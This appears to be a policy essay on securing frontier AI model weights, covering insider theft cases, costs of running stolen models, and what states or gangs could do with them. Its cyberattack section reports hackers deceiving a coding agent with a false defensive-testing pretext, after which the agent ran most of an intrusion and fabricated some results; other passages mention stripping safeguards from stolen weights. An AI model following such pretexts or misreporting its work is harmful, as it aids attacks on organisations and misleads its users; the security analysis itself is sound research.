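An employee already has a working login, a company laptop and the trust of colleagues, which a hacker might need months to obtain or imitate. In the best-documented cases at AI companies, employees took documents or, allegedly, code, rather than the weights of a frontier model. These cases give some idea of what a dishonest employee wants and which thefts good weight security would not prevent.

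### How Linwei Ding copied Google's designs

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software that helps AI chips run efficiently in its data centres. His job gave him access to confidential designs for the chips, the machines that hold them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 files containing these designs to a personal cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. He copied the files' contents into the Notes app on his company laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

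Ding seems to have wanted a better job, and then his own company. In June 2022, a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to develop software for training large AI models. Prosecutors argued at his trial that he uploaded more documents when investors asked for technical details, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). His lawyers replied that he never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them.

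Google logged file transfers and had a system for detecting data loss, but it took about 19 months to discover Ding's first uploads. On 8 December 2023, a Google investigator questioned him about other files he had uploaded from China six days earlier. Ding said he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted all his copies. After learning that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing, Google searched his earlier network activity and found the main theft at the end of the month. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to China.

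In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. He found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

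Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison for the trade-secret thefts and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too low. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and in October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies.

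### xAI's lawsuits and some older cases

In August 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Xuechen Li, a former researcher there. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, xAI alleged that he had admitted stealing trade secrets about its Grok model to take to OpenAI. A month later, xAI sued OpenAI over a wider set of secrets that included source code.

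Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026, and permanently dismissed an amended version in June. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) explains that xAI failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that its engineers knew he might have. According to Konduparty (2026), OpenAI said that Li never worked for the company and that it had no xAI secrets. The ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct, so it doesn't settle whether Li took anything.

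Peter Kim, an engineer at the chip company Broadcom, took trade secrets before he left and consulted them while working for a Chinese start-up. He pleaded guilty in 2022 and was sentenced to eight months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. Anthony Levandowski, later an executive at Uber, was sentenced to 18 months in prison for taking a trade secret from Google's self-driving car project. The judge called it the biggest trade-secret crime he had ever seen, according to the Department of Justice.

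Some recent cases at hardware companies involve smuggling. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* mentions that Taiwanese prosecutors detained an Nvidia employee in a chip-smuggling investigation, and that the co-founder of Super Micro was charged over server exports to China.

The sentences for stealing secrets were short compared with what a thief might hope to gain, and an employee who plans to leave the country may not expect to serve one. A developer therefore has to rely mainly on preventing theft or catching it early.

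### Why they took documents instead of weights

None of these four people is known to have taken a frontier model's weights. That is only weak evidence that departing employees rarely take them, because Kim and Levandowski did not work on frontier language models and the allegations against Li remain unproven. An employee who copied weights for a foreign government might also never appear in court. Weights have also leaked through people outside the developer who had a copy, as happened with a Mistral model in 2024. Still, there are good reasons to expect departing employees to prefer taking documents rather than weights.

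Documents are much smaller than model weights. If Ding's 1,000 files averaged one megabyte each, they would total a gigabyte, which takes about 13 minutes to upload at 10 megabits per second. The two-terabyte model in the earlier example would take 18.5 days at that rate. Ding could also spread his uploads over a year, so that each one added very little traffic.

Documents are also usually accessible to more employees than weights are. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 Google employees had access to many of the 105 documents at issue in his trial, although prosecutors maintained that Google restricted the secrets to staff whose work required them. Under RAND's SL2, by contrast, developers keep weights only on servers. In a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a group working on SL5, said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights. Based on her own contact with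 the companies, she estimated that most frontier developers were just completing SL2 and moving towards SL3, the level that is supposed to stop insiders (Thiergart, 2025, *Security*).

A new employer can also use know-how more easily than it can use a competitor's weights. An engineer can rewrite a stolen method as part of the new company's own code, whereas a copy of a competitor's model would be hard to explain if anyone found it. The law firm Beck Reed Riden argues in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that both weights and training methods easily qualify as trade secrets. But it is difficult to prove that a company used a stolen method. In the firm's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, the litigator Sarah Tishler explains that xAI had to show that OpenAI received and used the secrets, and that downloaded files alone are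 not enough.

Stolen weights are also hard to sell, whereas an employee doesn't need to find a buyer for know-how, because it makes them more valuable to their next employer or to investors. Ding circulated a document telling colleagues at Zhisuan that they had experience with Google's computing platform and "just need to replicate and upgrade it".

These reasons apply mostly to employees who want to advance their careers. They are much less reassuring when a foreign government or criminal group has paid an employee to copy the weights, since that employee already has a buyer.

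### Which insiders approval rules and logs would stop

A basic insider has ordinary skill and relies on the access their job gives them. A sophisticated insider has special technical skill, plans carefully or has outside help. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which excludes sophisticated insiders from its scope, distinguishes the two by their access instead.

Ding is a good example of a basic insider. He converted notes to PDFs, which takes some thought but no special skill. Judge Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At sentencing, however, he also called it a "systematic, brazen effort", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

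Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, is an example of an insider with outside backing. In August 2022, a jury found him guilty of acting as an agent of a foreign government without notice, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Judgment of Acquittal*, and he appealed. A government can give even an employee with little skill money, technical advice and somewhere to flee. At an AI company, the most dangerous insider might be an engineer who maintains the software that limits outgoing data and is paid by an intelligence service to leave a gap in it.

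Requiring a second person's approval should stop most basic insiders from copying weights, because they would have to justify the request to a colleague. But it works only if the colleague checks the request carefully. While Ding was in China, another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building on three days so that he would appear to be there. That employee may have thought it a harmless favour, and busy colleagues could approve access requests for the same reason. A sophisticated insider could also have a genuine reason for access, or recruit the person who approves it. Contractors pose the same risk, since Lapsus$ paid suppliers' staff to approve its logins.

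Access logs help stop a theft only if somebody checks them in time. Google later learned from its logs what Ding had taken, but the files had been in his personal account for months. If Google had searched his full history on 8 December, when it first questioned him, it would probably have discovered the main theft three weeks earlier. With weights, an alarm has to go off during the transfer, because the developer can't get a copied model back. Such alarms should catch most basic insiders, particularly if a cap on outgoing data slows the transfer. A sophisticated insider might alter the logs, or copy the weights in small pieces during legitimate work.

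To stop sophisticated insiders, a developer needs controls that don't depend on judging who is honest, such as restricted interfaces and data limits that no single employee can change. These controls would also best contain a hacker who has stolen an employee's account.

### What an employee can carry away in conversation

Even perfect control of the weights would leave a developer's methods exposed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how someone might steal what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. With help from 20 experts, they identified 44 kinds of attack. Most also apply to weights, but they added six that matter mainly because people can communicate insights:

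- getting somebody to reveal an insight in conversation
- learning it from a former employee
- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside
- reading a screen over somebody's shoulder
- tampering with training data so that a model later gives insights away.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal a secret. Participants in their workshop thought that an insight as important as the attention mechanism, the basis of modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Approval rules and data limits would not prevent such a leak. The participants consistently treated human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and coaxing people to talk, as the most serious type of threat.

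The researchers defined five security levels, each meant to protect against a corresponding class of attacker. The table gives examples of the weight protections that each level adds.

| Insight security level | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|
| 1 | Private copies of AI systems for internal tests; software that detects intrusions |
| 2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff; protection for whistleblowers |
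| 3 | Formal compartments for research; software that looks for unusual behaviour; no personal devices for AI research |
| 4 | Two-person access to the most sensitive insights; strict travel rules; reporting of relationships; mandatory holidays, during which irregularities may come to light |
| 5 | Security clearance for some insights; no remote work on them; living quarters on site |

Compartments limit how much one person can take. At level 4, they should restrict a foreign state's spy inside the company to one area of research. But researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which makes strict compartments hard to maintain.

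Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights. Such a company could stop most attempts to copy its model and still lose a researcher who knows how to build an equally good one. The researcher wouldn't need to access the weights, or even take any files if they had a good memory.

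This weakens partial security less than it seems to, because few criminal groups have the resources to use stolen training methods. The main exceptions are methods for improving a finished model, such as fine-tuning it or connecting it to software that helps it carry out longer tasks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that these are cheap enough for small teams, or even individuals, to apply to publicly available models. A developer worried about dangerous capabilities spreading to many actors should therefore protect these methods more carefully than their low cost might suggest.

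### What stricter insider programmes cost

Software that looks for suspicious behaviour will mostly flag innocent people, because thieves are rare. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, two of whom are thieves, and the software flags 90 per cent of thieves and 2 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 40 innocent employees and one or two thieves. If investigators treat each of the 40 as a suspect, the company may lose people it needs, and others may hesitate to report their own mistakes.

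Secrecy also slows research. Thiergart thinks that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of American government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that the strictest measures are expensive, but disagreed about whether the extra security was worth it. Rules against talking to outsiders could also discourage employees from raising safety concerns. The whistleblower protections from level 2 become more important at level 4, which includes reviews of what employees publish and rules for their social media use.

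Foreign staff are likely to bear more of the burden than their colleagues. Thiergart informally estimates that an extremely high proportion of AI companies' technical staff are not US citizens, and she doubts that the companies could replace those in critical positions. She also considers government security clearances too slow for the industry. Even a rule that doesn't mention nationality can affect some groups more than others. Google automatically limited network access for employees travelling to countries including China, which is a sensible precaution but falls hardest on people with family there.

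Some recent suspicions have been unfounded. In 2021, a judge acquitted Professor Anming Hu of all charges in a case brought under the China Initiative, according to LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021). The Biden administration ended the initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage, in 2022, according to The Wire China. During Ding's case, Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought it if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. These cases don't show how many researchers avoid or leave AI companies because of such suspicion, but a Chinese-born engineer could reasonably worry about it.

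Nationality is also a poor guide to who will steal. Chhabria thought the evidence suggested that Ding wanted to make money, and an employee of any nationality could have that motive. A developer can avoid much of the unfairness by applying the same limits to everyone with the same access. This is easier for weights than for know-how, because very few people need to copy a model but nearly every researcher needs to discuss ideas. For the same reason, a developer can protect its weights fairly well without monitoring its employees' travel, friendships and conversations, but it may have to monitor all three to seriously protect its methods.

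## What states and non-state groups could do with stolen weights

To cause harm with stolen weights, a thief has to run the model and act on its answers. Running it takes AI chips, software that loads the weights and handles requests, and people who can fix both when they fail. What else the thief needs depends on the harm. Hacking takes little more than an internet connection, but making a biological weapon takes a laboratory and skilled people, and monitoring a whole population takes access to its messages and a police force. States have more of these resources than gangs or terrorist groups do, though the difference is fairly small for some harms.

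### What it takes to run a stolen model

Most developers of closed models keep the models' sizes secret, so the example here is an open-weight model, Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists results close to those of the leading American models of the time on many tests. The model's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, somewhat less than the two-terabyte model in the earlier examples.

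Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on 64 or more AI chips, according to Hyperstack, a company that rents them out. That recommendation is for serving many users efficiently, and a thief with few users needs far fewer chips. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running the model with a widely used program, gives a minimum of eight recent Nvidia or AMD chips. Runpod's *Deploying Kimi K3 in 4-bit on a single 8xB300 Pod* reports that eight Nvidia B300 chips cost $71.92 an hour and that going from an empty account to a working model takes about an hour. Hyperstack also got the model running on 32 older chips that the official instructions don't support.

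| Rented hardware | Price per hour | Price for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 8 Nvidia B300 chips | $71.92 | about $52,000 |
| 32 older Nvidia H100 chips | $64 | about $46,000 |
| 64 B300 chips, at the same price per chip | about $575 | about $414,000 |

A crime syndicate with RAND's OC3 budget of $1 million could rent the eight B300 chips for about 19 months, or 64 of them for about ten weeks. An OC2 attacker with $10,000 could rent the eight for nearly six days. Runpod's set-up handles about 16 requests at a time, which is plenty for a terrorist cell asking it questions or a gang running a few hacking agents, but it would be far too slow for a service with thousands of users. The eight chips have 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, so a two-terabyte model would also just fit.

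Renting chips in secret looks feasible too. CoreWeave, a large cloud company, lets customers upload their own weights and handles the deployment. A company that does this routinely may have no easy way to tell that one customer's files are stolen. It knows who is paying, but a gang could use a front company or somebody else's login. Hiding the hardware is not especially hard either, since eight chips fit in one machine and 64 in eight.

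In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee suggests that a developer could recognise its own model by training it to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then trying the phrase on any suspicious copy. This could expose a thief who offers the model to the public. It doesn't help with a copy that only the thief can use, unless the cloud company hosting it cooperates.

Software and staff are probably a bigger obstacle than chips. People who want to run Kimi K3 can download a ready-made package, and Moonshot contributed some of the code that makes it run efficiently. Nobody has published such a package for a closed model, so a thief has to write one or steal the developer's. Stealing it is plausible, because TeamPCP said the files it took from Mistral included code for running models. A thief who compressed the weights heavily to make them easier to steal may also have to repair the model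 with further training, which takes people who have trained large models before. A state can assign engineers to this work, while a gang has to hire them or hope that another AI model can do it.

### Cyberattacks and fraud

Hackers can already automate much of an attack with models they haven't stolen. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers told Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive security tests. The agent then carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about 30 organisations, and the group broke into a small number of them. The agent also made up some of its results, so the hackers had to check them.

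This group bypassed the model's safeguards without having the weights, but Anthropic could still monitor its account, which is how the campaign became public. With a stolen copy of the weights, the hackers could have avoided that monitoring.

How much a stolen model adds also depends on what hackers can download for free. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart compared Kimi K3 with the best closed models, whose system-level safeguards they had switched off. That is close to the choice a criminal faces between a free model and a stolen one. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

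- On 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, which is the most serious outcome. The most capable closed models did so on 20 of the 41 on average.
- On a 32-step simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the strongest of them finished six or seven times in ten.

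In mid-2026, a gang with stolen weights would have had a large advantage over one using freely available weights, at least against difficult targets, but many targets are easy. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run campaigns seen so far relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, which cheaper tools can also find. They conclude that AI does not yet let attackers break into well-maintained systems. AISI's later tests of the Astra models make that conclusion less certain, although the test network lacked the latest software fixes.

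Of the harms compared here, hacking is probably where a small group comes closest to matching a state. A state would still get more out of the same model, because it can run thousands of copies and has analysts who can use what the hackers find. But a gang can profit from stealing passwords or locking a database for ransom without any analysts.

Stolen weights would probably help least with fraud. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that criminals' use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, though there is little systematic data on how common it is. Fraudsters mainly need fluent, plausible messages, which models that anyone can download can already write. A better model might run long conversations with more victims at once, but the fraudster would still have to collect and launder the money.

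### Whether a novice could make a biological weapon

Bengio and colleagues explain that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Someone who stole the weights could remove those safeguards, but it is much less clear whether a novice could turn the model's advice into a working weapon.

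The best public evidence comes from a laboratory trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was harmless. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

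The trial's three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of those without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three. A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without it. The difference was just short of statistical significance. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to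 2.62.

The participants' accounts may explain why the effect was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. In the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, and a beginner may not notice such mistakes.

The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous requests. A thief could run stolen weights the same way, so the trial is more relevant to theft than a test of the ordinary products would have been. A thief could also train away the model's own tendency to refuse.

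The trial cannot rule out that AI helps novices a good deal, because so few people in either group completed the core tasks. A trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, and about a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it.

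The trial was easier than making a weapon in some ways, because Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. It was also harder in some ways, because the participants worked alone, for four hours a day, and could not study at home. A determined group could spend years on the problem and recruit a trained biologist.

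The trial is also weak evidence about what models released since, or a model stolen in 2027, would do. The participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, and many struggled to use their models well. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model. Hong and colleagues point out that newer tools built for biology make far fewer errors in analysing sequences, which the models in the trial did badly. They warn that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is still good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks.

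AI helped much more in tests without a laboratory. Zhang cites a March 2026 study in which novices with AI answered questions on biosecurity topics about four times as accurately as novices with only internet search. The novices with AI used some of the same models as the participants in the laboratory trial. Together, the two studies suggest that novices with mid-2025 models lacked practical skill more than information. If that is still true, those who already have laboratories and trained staff gain most from a stolen model, and most of them are states.

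### Why developers separate novices from experts

Several developers' safety policies treat helping beginners and helping experts as different dangers. Zhang collected the descriptions of possible attackers from twelve companies' policies as of April 2026. The table gives five companies' descriptions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Developer | Less skilled users | Experts and well-resourced teams |
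|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Moderately resourced teams with expert backing |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background | Experts |
| Microsoft | People with medium skill, such as a science education | People with doctoral-level training |
| Meta | People with low or moderate skill | Highly skilled people and well-resourced groups |
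| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | None described |

Beginners such as science graduates don't know how to make weapons that other people have already made, so a model can help them by explaining existing methods and correcting their mistakes. There are so many science graduates that this help could add a lot of potential attackers, and Anthropic (2024) saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much.

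Weapons scientists in a state programme already know the existing methods. A model would make such a programme much more dangerous only if it contributed something new, such as a more destructive weapon or a solution to a problem that has held the scientists up. Far fewer groups could use that help, but each could do more damage with it. A model can probably explain known methods more easily than it can invent new ones, so a developer should expect to cross the lower threshold first.

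The thresholds are meant to cover stolen models as well as ordinary use. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, testers had to assume that theft was possible, and so test models without their safety training. They also had to allow for any further training and tools that a realistic attacker could afford. How much to allow for depends on which attacker the testers have in mind, and Zhang complains that many policies leave this vague. Some use terms such as "well-resourced" without defining them, and four of the twelve policies describe no attackers for these weapons.

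According to Google DeepMind's policy, the people who would gain most from a model's help with such weapons are unlikely to be able to steal it, at least with the skill of RAND's OC3 groups. This complicates the case for protecting weights from terrorists. An isolated extremist with a biology degree will not break into a frontier developer. The danger arises only if a more skilled thief passes the weights to such a person, or if a group has both good hackers and an interest in weapons it can't yet make. Few groups fit that description today, but more might if AI continues to make hacking easier for people without training.

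### What only a state can do

A terrorist group could ask a stolen model for tactical advice, but it has no air force or satellite imagery to use the model with. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says governments see advanced AI as a means to military dominance. To use a stolen model that way, a government has to connect it to its own forces and intelligence, and has to trust it. If a developer can train a model to react to a secret phrase, as Banerjee suggests, a foreign army may reasonably wonder whether the model has other hidden behaviours.

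For surveillance, the thief's own data matters more than the model. If a government had the model assess one message a day from each of 10 million people, and each message took five seconds, it would need about 36 of Runpod's eight-chip machines, each processing 16 messages at a time. Renting them would cost roughly $23 million a year. Many governments could afford this, and a smaller model that anyone can download might do the job nearly as well. A criminal gang might be able to pay for the machines too, but it can't order telephone companies to hand over everybody's messages or send police to arrest the people who wrote them.

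For AI research, which state steals the weights matters as much as whether the thief is a state or a gang. Banerjee doubts that weights alone reveal much about how a developer trained its model, unless the model learned from internal documents and a thief can get it to repeat them. He thinks an unreleased model would be more valuable to steal. If such a model made research five times as fast, a country that was behind could use it to catch up with or overtake the leader.

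That country would also need a great deal of computing power to run experiments. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, according to a figure that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. North Korea could run a stolen model on eight rented chips, but it would struggle to test the model's research ideas at full scale. Partial security does little to reduce this harm, because it is not expected to stop the thieves who could make the most of a model that does AI research.

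### Whether states or non-state groups are the greater danger

Banerjee thinks states are the ones to worry about. He considers it very unlikely that AI tools will let many weaker hackers steal frontier weights, and says that even if they did, he would not be concerned about those hackers, because states would be "worse and scarier". He makes this point briefly, in a footnote to a post he calls hastily written, but his list of uses for stolen weights gives it some support. Speeding up AI research takes resources that only a few states have, and he assumes that the only countries willing to buy a stolen model, perhaps for more than $100 million, would be those racing to build more advanced AI.

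Hendrycks and colleagues first ask whether anyone could stop the holder of a model from using it. They expect leading states to restrain one another roughly as nuclear powers do, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed about to dominate the others through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, attack its data centres. Each state knows this, so none dares to bid openly for dominance. Terrorists are harder to threaten, so Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep dangerous models and advanced chips out of terrorists' hands altogether.

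In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a commentary published with the paper, Hendrycks applies this to the security of weights. He calls security against the leading states, at SL5, "remarkably daunting" and arguably much less crucial than stopping insiders and non-state groups, for which he suggests SL3 or SL4. His proposal that governments track large purchases of chips may work less well, because a group that rents eight chips for a month never appears as a buyer. Cloud companies would have to check their customers as well.

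Readers of the commentary raised good objections to the part about states. One thought cyberattacks could disable data centres for only days or weeks. Another pointed out that a state could put its computers deep underground, and that its rivals might not be able to tell when its AI had become dangerous. Theft makes these problems worse, because rivals can't threaten to sabotage something they don't know about. A government that copies a finished model doesn't have to build a conspicuous project of its own, and it has good reasons to keep the theft secret.

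Deterrence has a mixed record against states. Fear of retaliation did not prevent the Chinese campaign against 30 organisations or North Korea's thefts of cryptocurrency. Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned with much larger acts, such as a bid for global dominance, and a government has far more to lose from attempting one because others know where to retaliate. But if deterrence works only against the largest acts, a state can still use a stolen model for spying, theft and repression.

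For non-state groups, the usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect whose members released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo underground in 1995 and killed 13 people. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the attack, and it supports their view in one respect, because it shows that some groups are willing to kill strangers indiscriminately and that the power of the Japanese state did not deter this one. One of the readers drew nearly the opposite lesson, because the sect had spent a great deal of time making the gas and killed about as many people as a lone gunman might.

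Both readings seem right. Aum intended to kill on a mass scale but lacked the ability to do it with the chemical it had made. A model that supplied that ability would have made the sect far more dangerous than its death toll suggests. Hong and colleagues' trial gives some reason to doubt that mid-2025 models could have done so, but it tested novices working on a virus, whereas Aum had already made its weapon. The case of one sect also doesn't show how many such groups there are.

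Criminals are easier to deter than terrorists, who are especially hard to deter. A gang that wants money can lose it and its members can go to prison, as the South Korean ARTEX case shows, and it has little to gain from an epidemic. The gangs most able to steal a model are therefore not the groups most likely to use it for mass killing. For biological weapons, the argument that non-state groups are the greater danger depends on weights passing from criminal gangs to terrorists.

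Banerjee's argument is stronger for AI research, military use and surveillance, where a small group can do little with the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues have the stronger argument for weapons that a small group could make, provided that future models help beginners much more than the mid-2025 ones did. North Korea fits neither account well. Unlike a gang, it has weapons programmes that could use a model's advice. It also has leaders whom other states can threaten, which a terrorist group may not. But it has too little computing power to gain much in AI research, and it has kept stealing despite sanctions.

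## How risk grows with the number of holders

The argument for partial security depends heavily on whether Banerjee or Hendrycks is right about which holders are most dangerous, and simple probability shows how much.

Suppose that holder i has a probability pᵢ of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that the holders act independently. The chance that holder i causes no catastrophe is 1 − pᵢ. Multiplying these chances together gives the chance that nobody causes one, so the total risk is:

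1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

When the probabilities are small, this is close to their sum. The table applies the formula to one leading state and 20 lesser holders, such as gangs and smaller states. In the first case, all 21 are equally dangerous. In the second, the leading state is 100 times as dangerous as each of the others.

| | All 21 at 0.5% a year | State at 5%, the others at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
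| One-year risk if all 21 have the weights | 10% | 5.9% |
| One-year risk if only the state has them | 0.5% | 5% |
| Ten-year risk if all 21 have the weights | 65% | 46% |
| Ten-year risk if only the state has them | 5% | 40% |

Keeping out the 20 lesser holders removes about 95 per cent of the yearly risk in the first case. In the second, it removes about 16 per cent of the risk, which is less than one percentage point. The state contributes as much risk as the 20 lesser holders combined when it is 20 times as dangerous as each of them. The argument for partial security therefore depends on how danger is distributed among holders, as well as on how many there are.

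These probabilities are invented and hard to replace with real ones. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the security of model weights among the ways to stop dangerous AI from spreading, but does not estimate how much risk an additional holder adds. Studies of what people can do with a model, such as the laboratory trial with novices, don't give a yearly probability of catastrophe either.

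The formula also leaves out how bad a catastrophe is. Suppose each of 20 gangs has a 0.5 per cent chance a year of causing $10 billion in damage, and a state has the same chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected damage is then $1 billion a year from the gangs together and $5 billion from the state, so keeping out the gangs removes nearly all the chance of an incident but only a sixth of the expected damage.

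Most people who want a frontier model will never get one. If each of the 20 lesser holders in the first case had only a 5 per cent chance of stealing the weights, together they would add about half a percentage point to the yearly risk instead of 9.5 points. A long list of possible thieves therefore does not by itself show that better security would remove much risk.

### Well-meaning holders who misjudge the danger

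A holder can cause a catastrophe without wanting one. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the unilateralist's curse, which can arise even in a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member can take some action alone, and each does so if they judge that it would do more good than harm. If the action is in fact harmful, one overly optimistic member is enough to cause the harm, and a larger group is more likely to include such a member.

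If each of N people independently has a probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In one published example, the action's true value is −1, and each person's estimate of it has a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A person judges the action to be good only if their error is above +1, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that somebody acts is then about 50 per cent in a group of four, 58 per cent in a group of five and 97 per cent in a group of 21.

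With stolen weights, the harmful action might be publishing them. A politically motivated hacker could sincerely believe that a powerful model should belong to everyone. Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar case from the 1970s, when only four governments are thought to have known how the hydrogen bomb worked, and all four had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the design together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was more harmful than helping other countries build the bomb.

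*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also applies the curse to AI developers. It points out that even those who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious one may determine the outcome. The paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programmes probably couldn't train a frontier model, but some could probably run a stolen one.

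People who know about the curse can correct for it by acting only when they think the benefit is large. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, under certain assumptions, each person in a group of four should act only if they estimate the value to be at least 1. In the example above, this would reduce the chance that somebody acts from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent. The group could also vote, or agree to follow the law. These remedies might work for companies that hold a model legally and know about one another, but they are much less likely to work for thieves, who have already broken the law and may not know who else has a copy.

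The same independence is useful when an action is good. If its true value is +1, a single person would wrongly decide against it 16 per cent of the time, but at least one of five people would almost certainly act. Bostrom and colleagues concede that, historically, people who defied their peers may have done more good than harm. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. But they add that the successes may be easier to remember than the failures. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply posted on an online forum, builds on their concession.

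The objection is good against a general rule of conformity, but it is weaker for model weights. An employee can expose a developer's wrongdoing without publishing its model, and nobody can take a published model back. Publishing one by mistake is therefore much more harmful than it would be if the holder could reverse the decision.

### From 20 holders to a whole population

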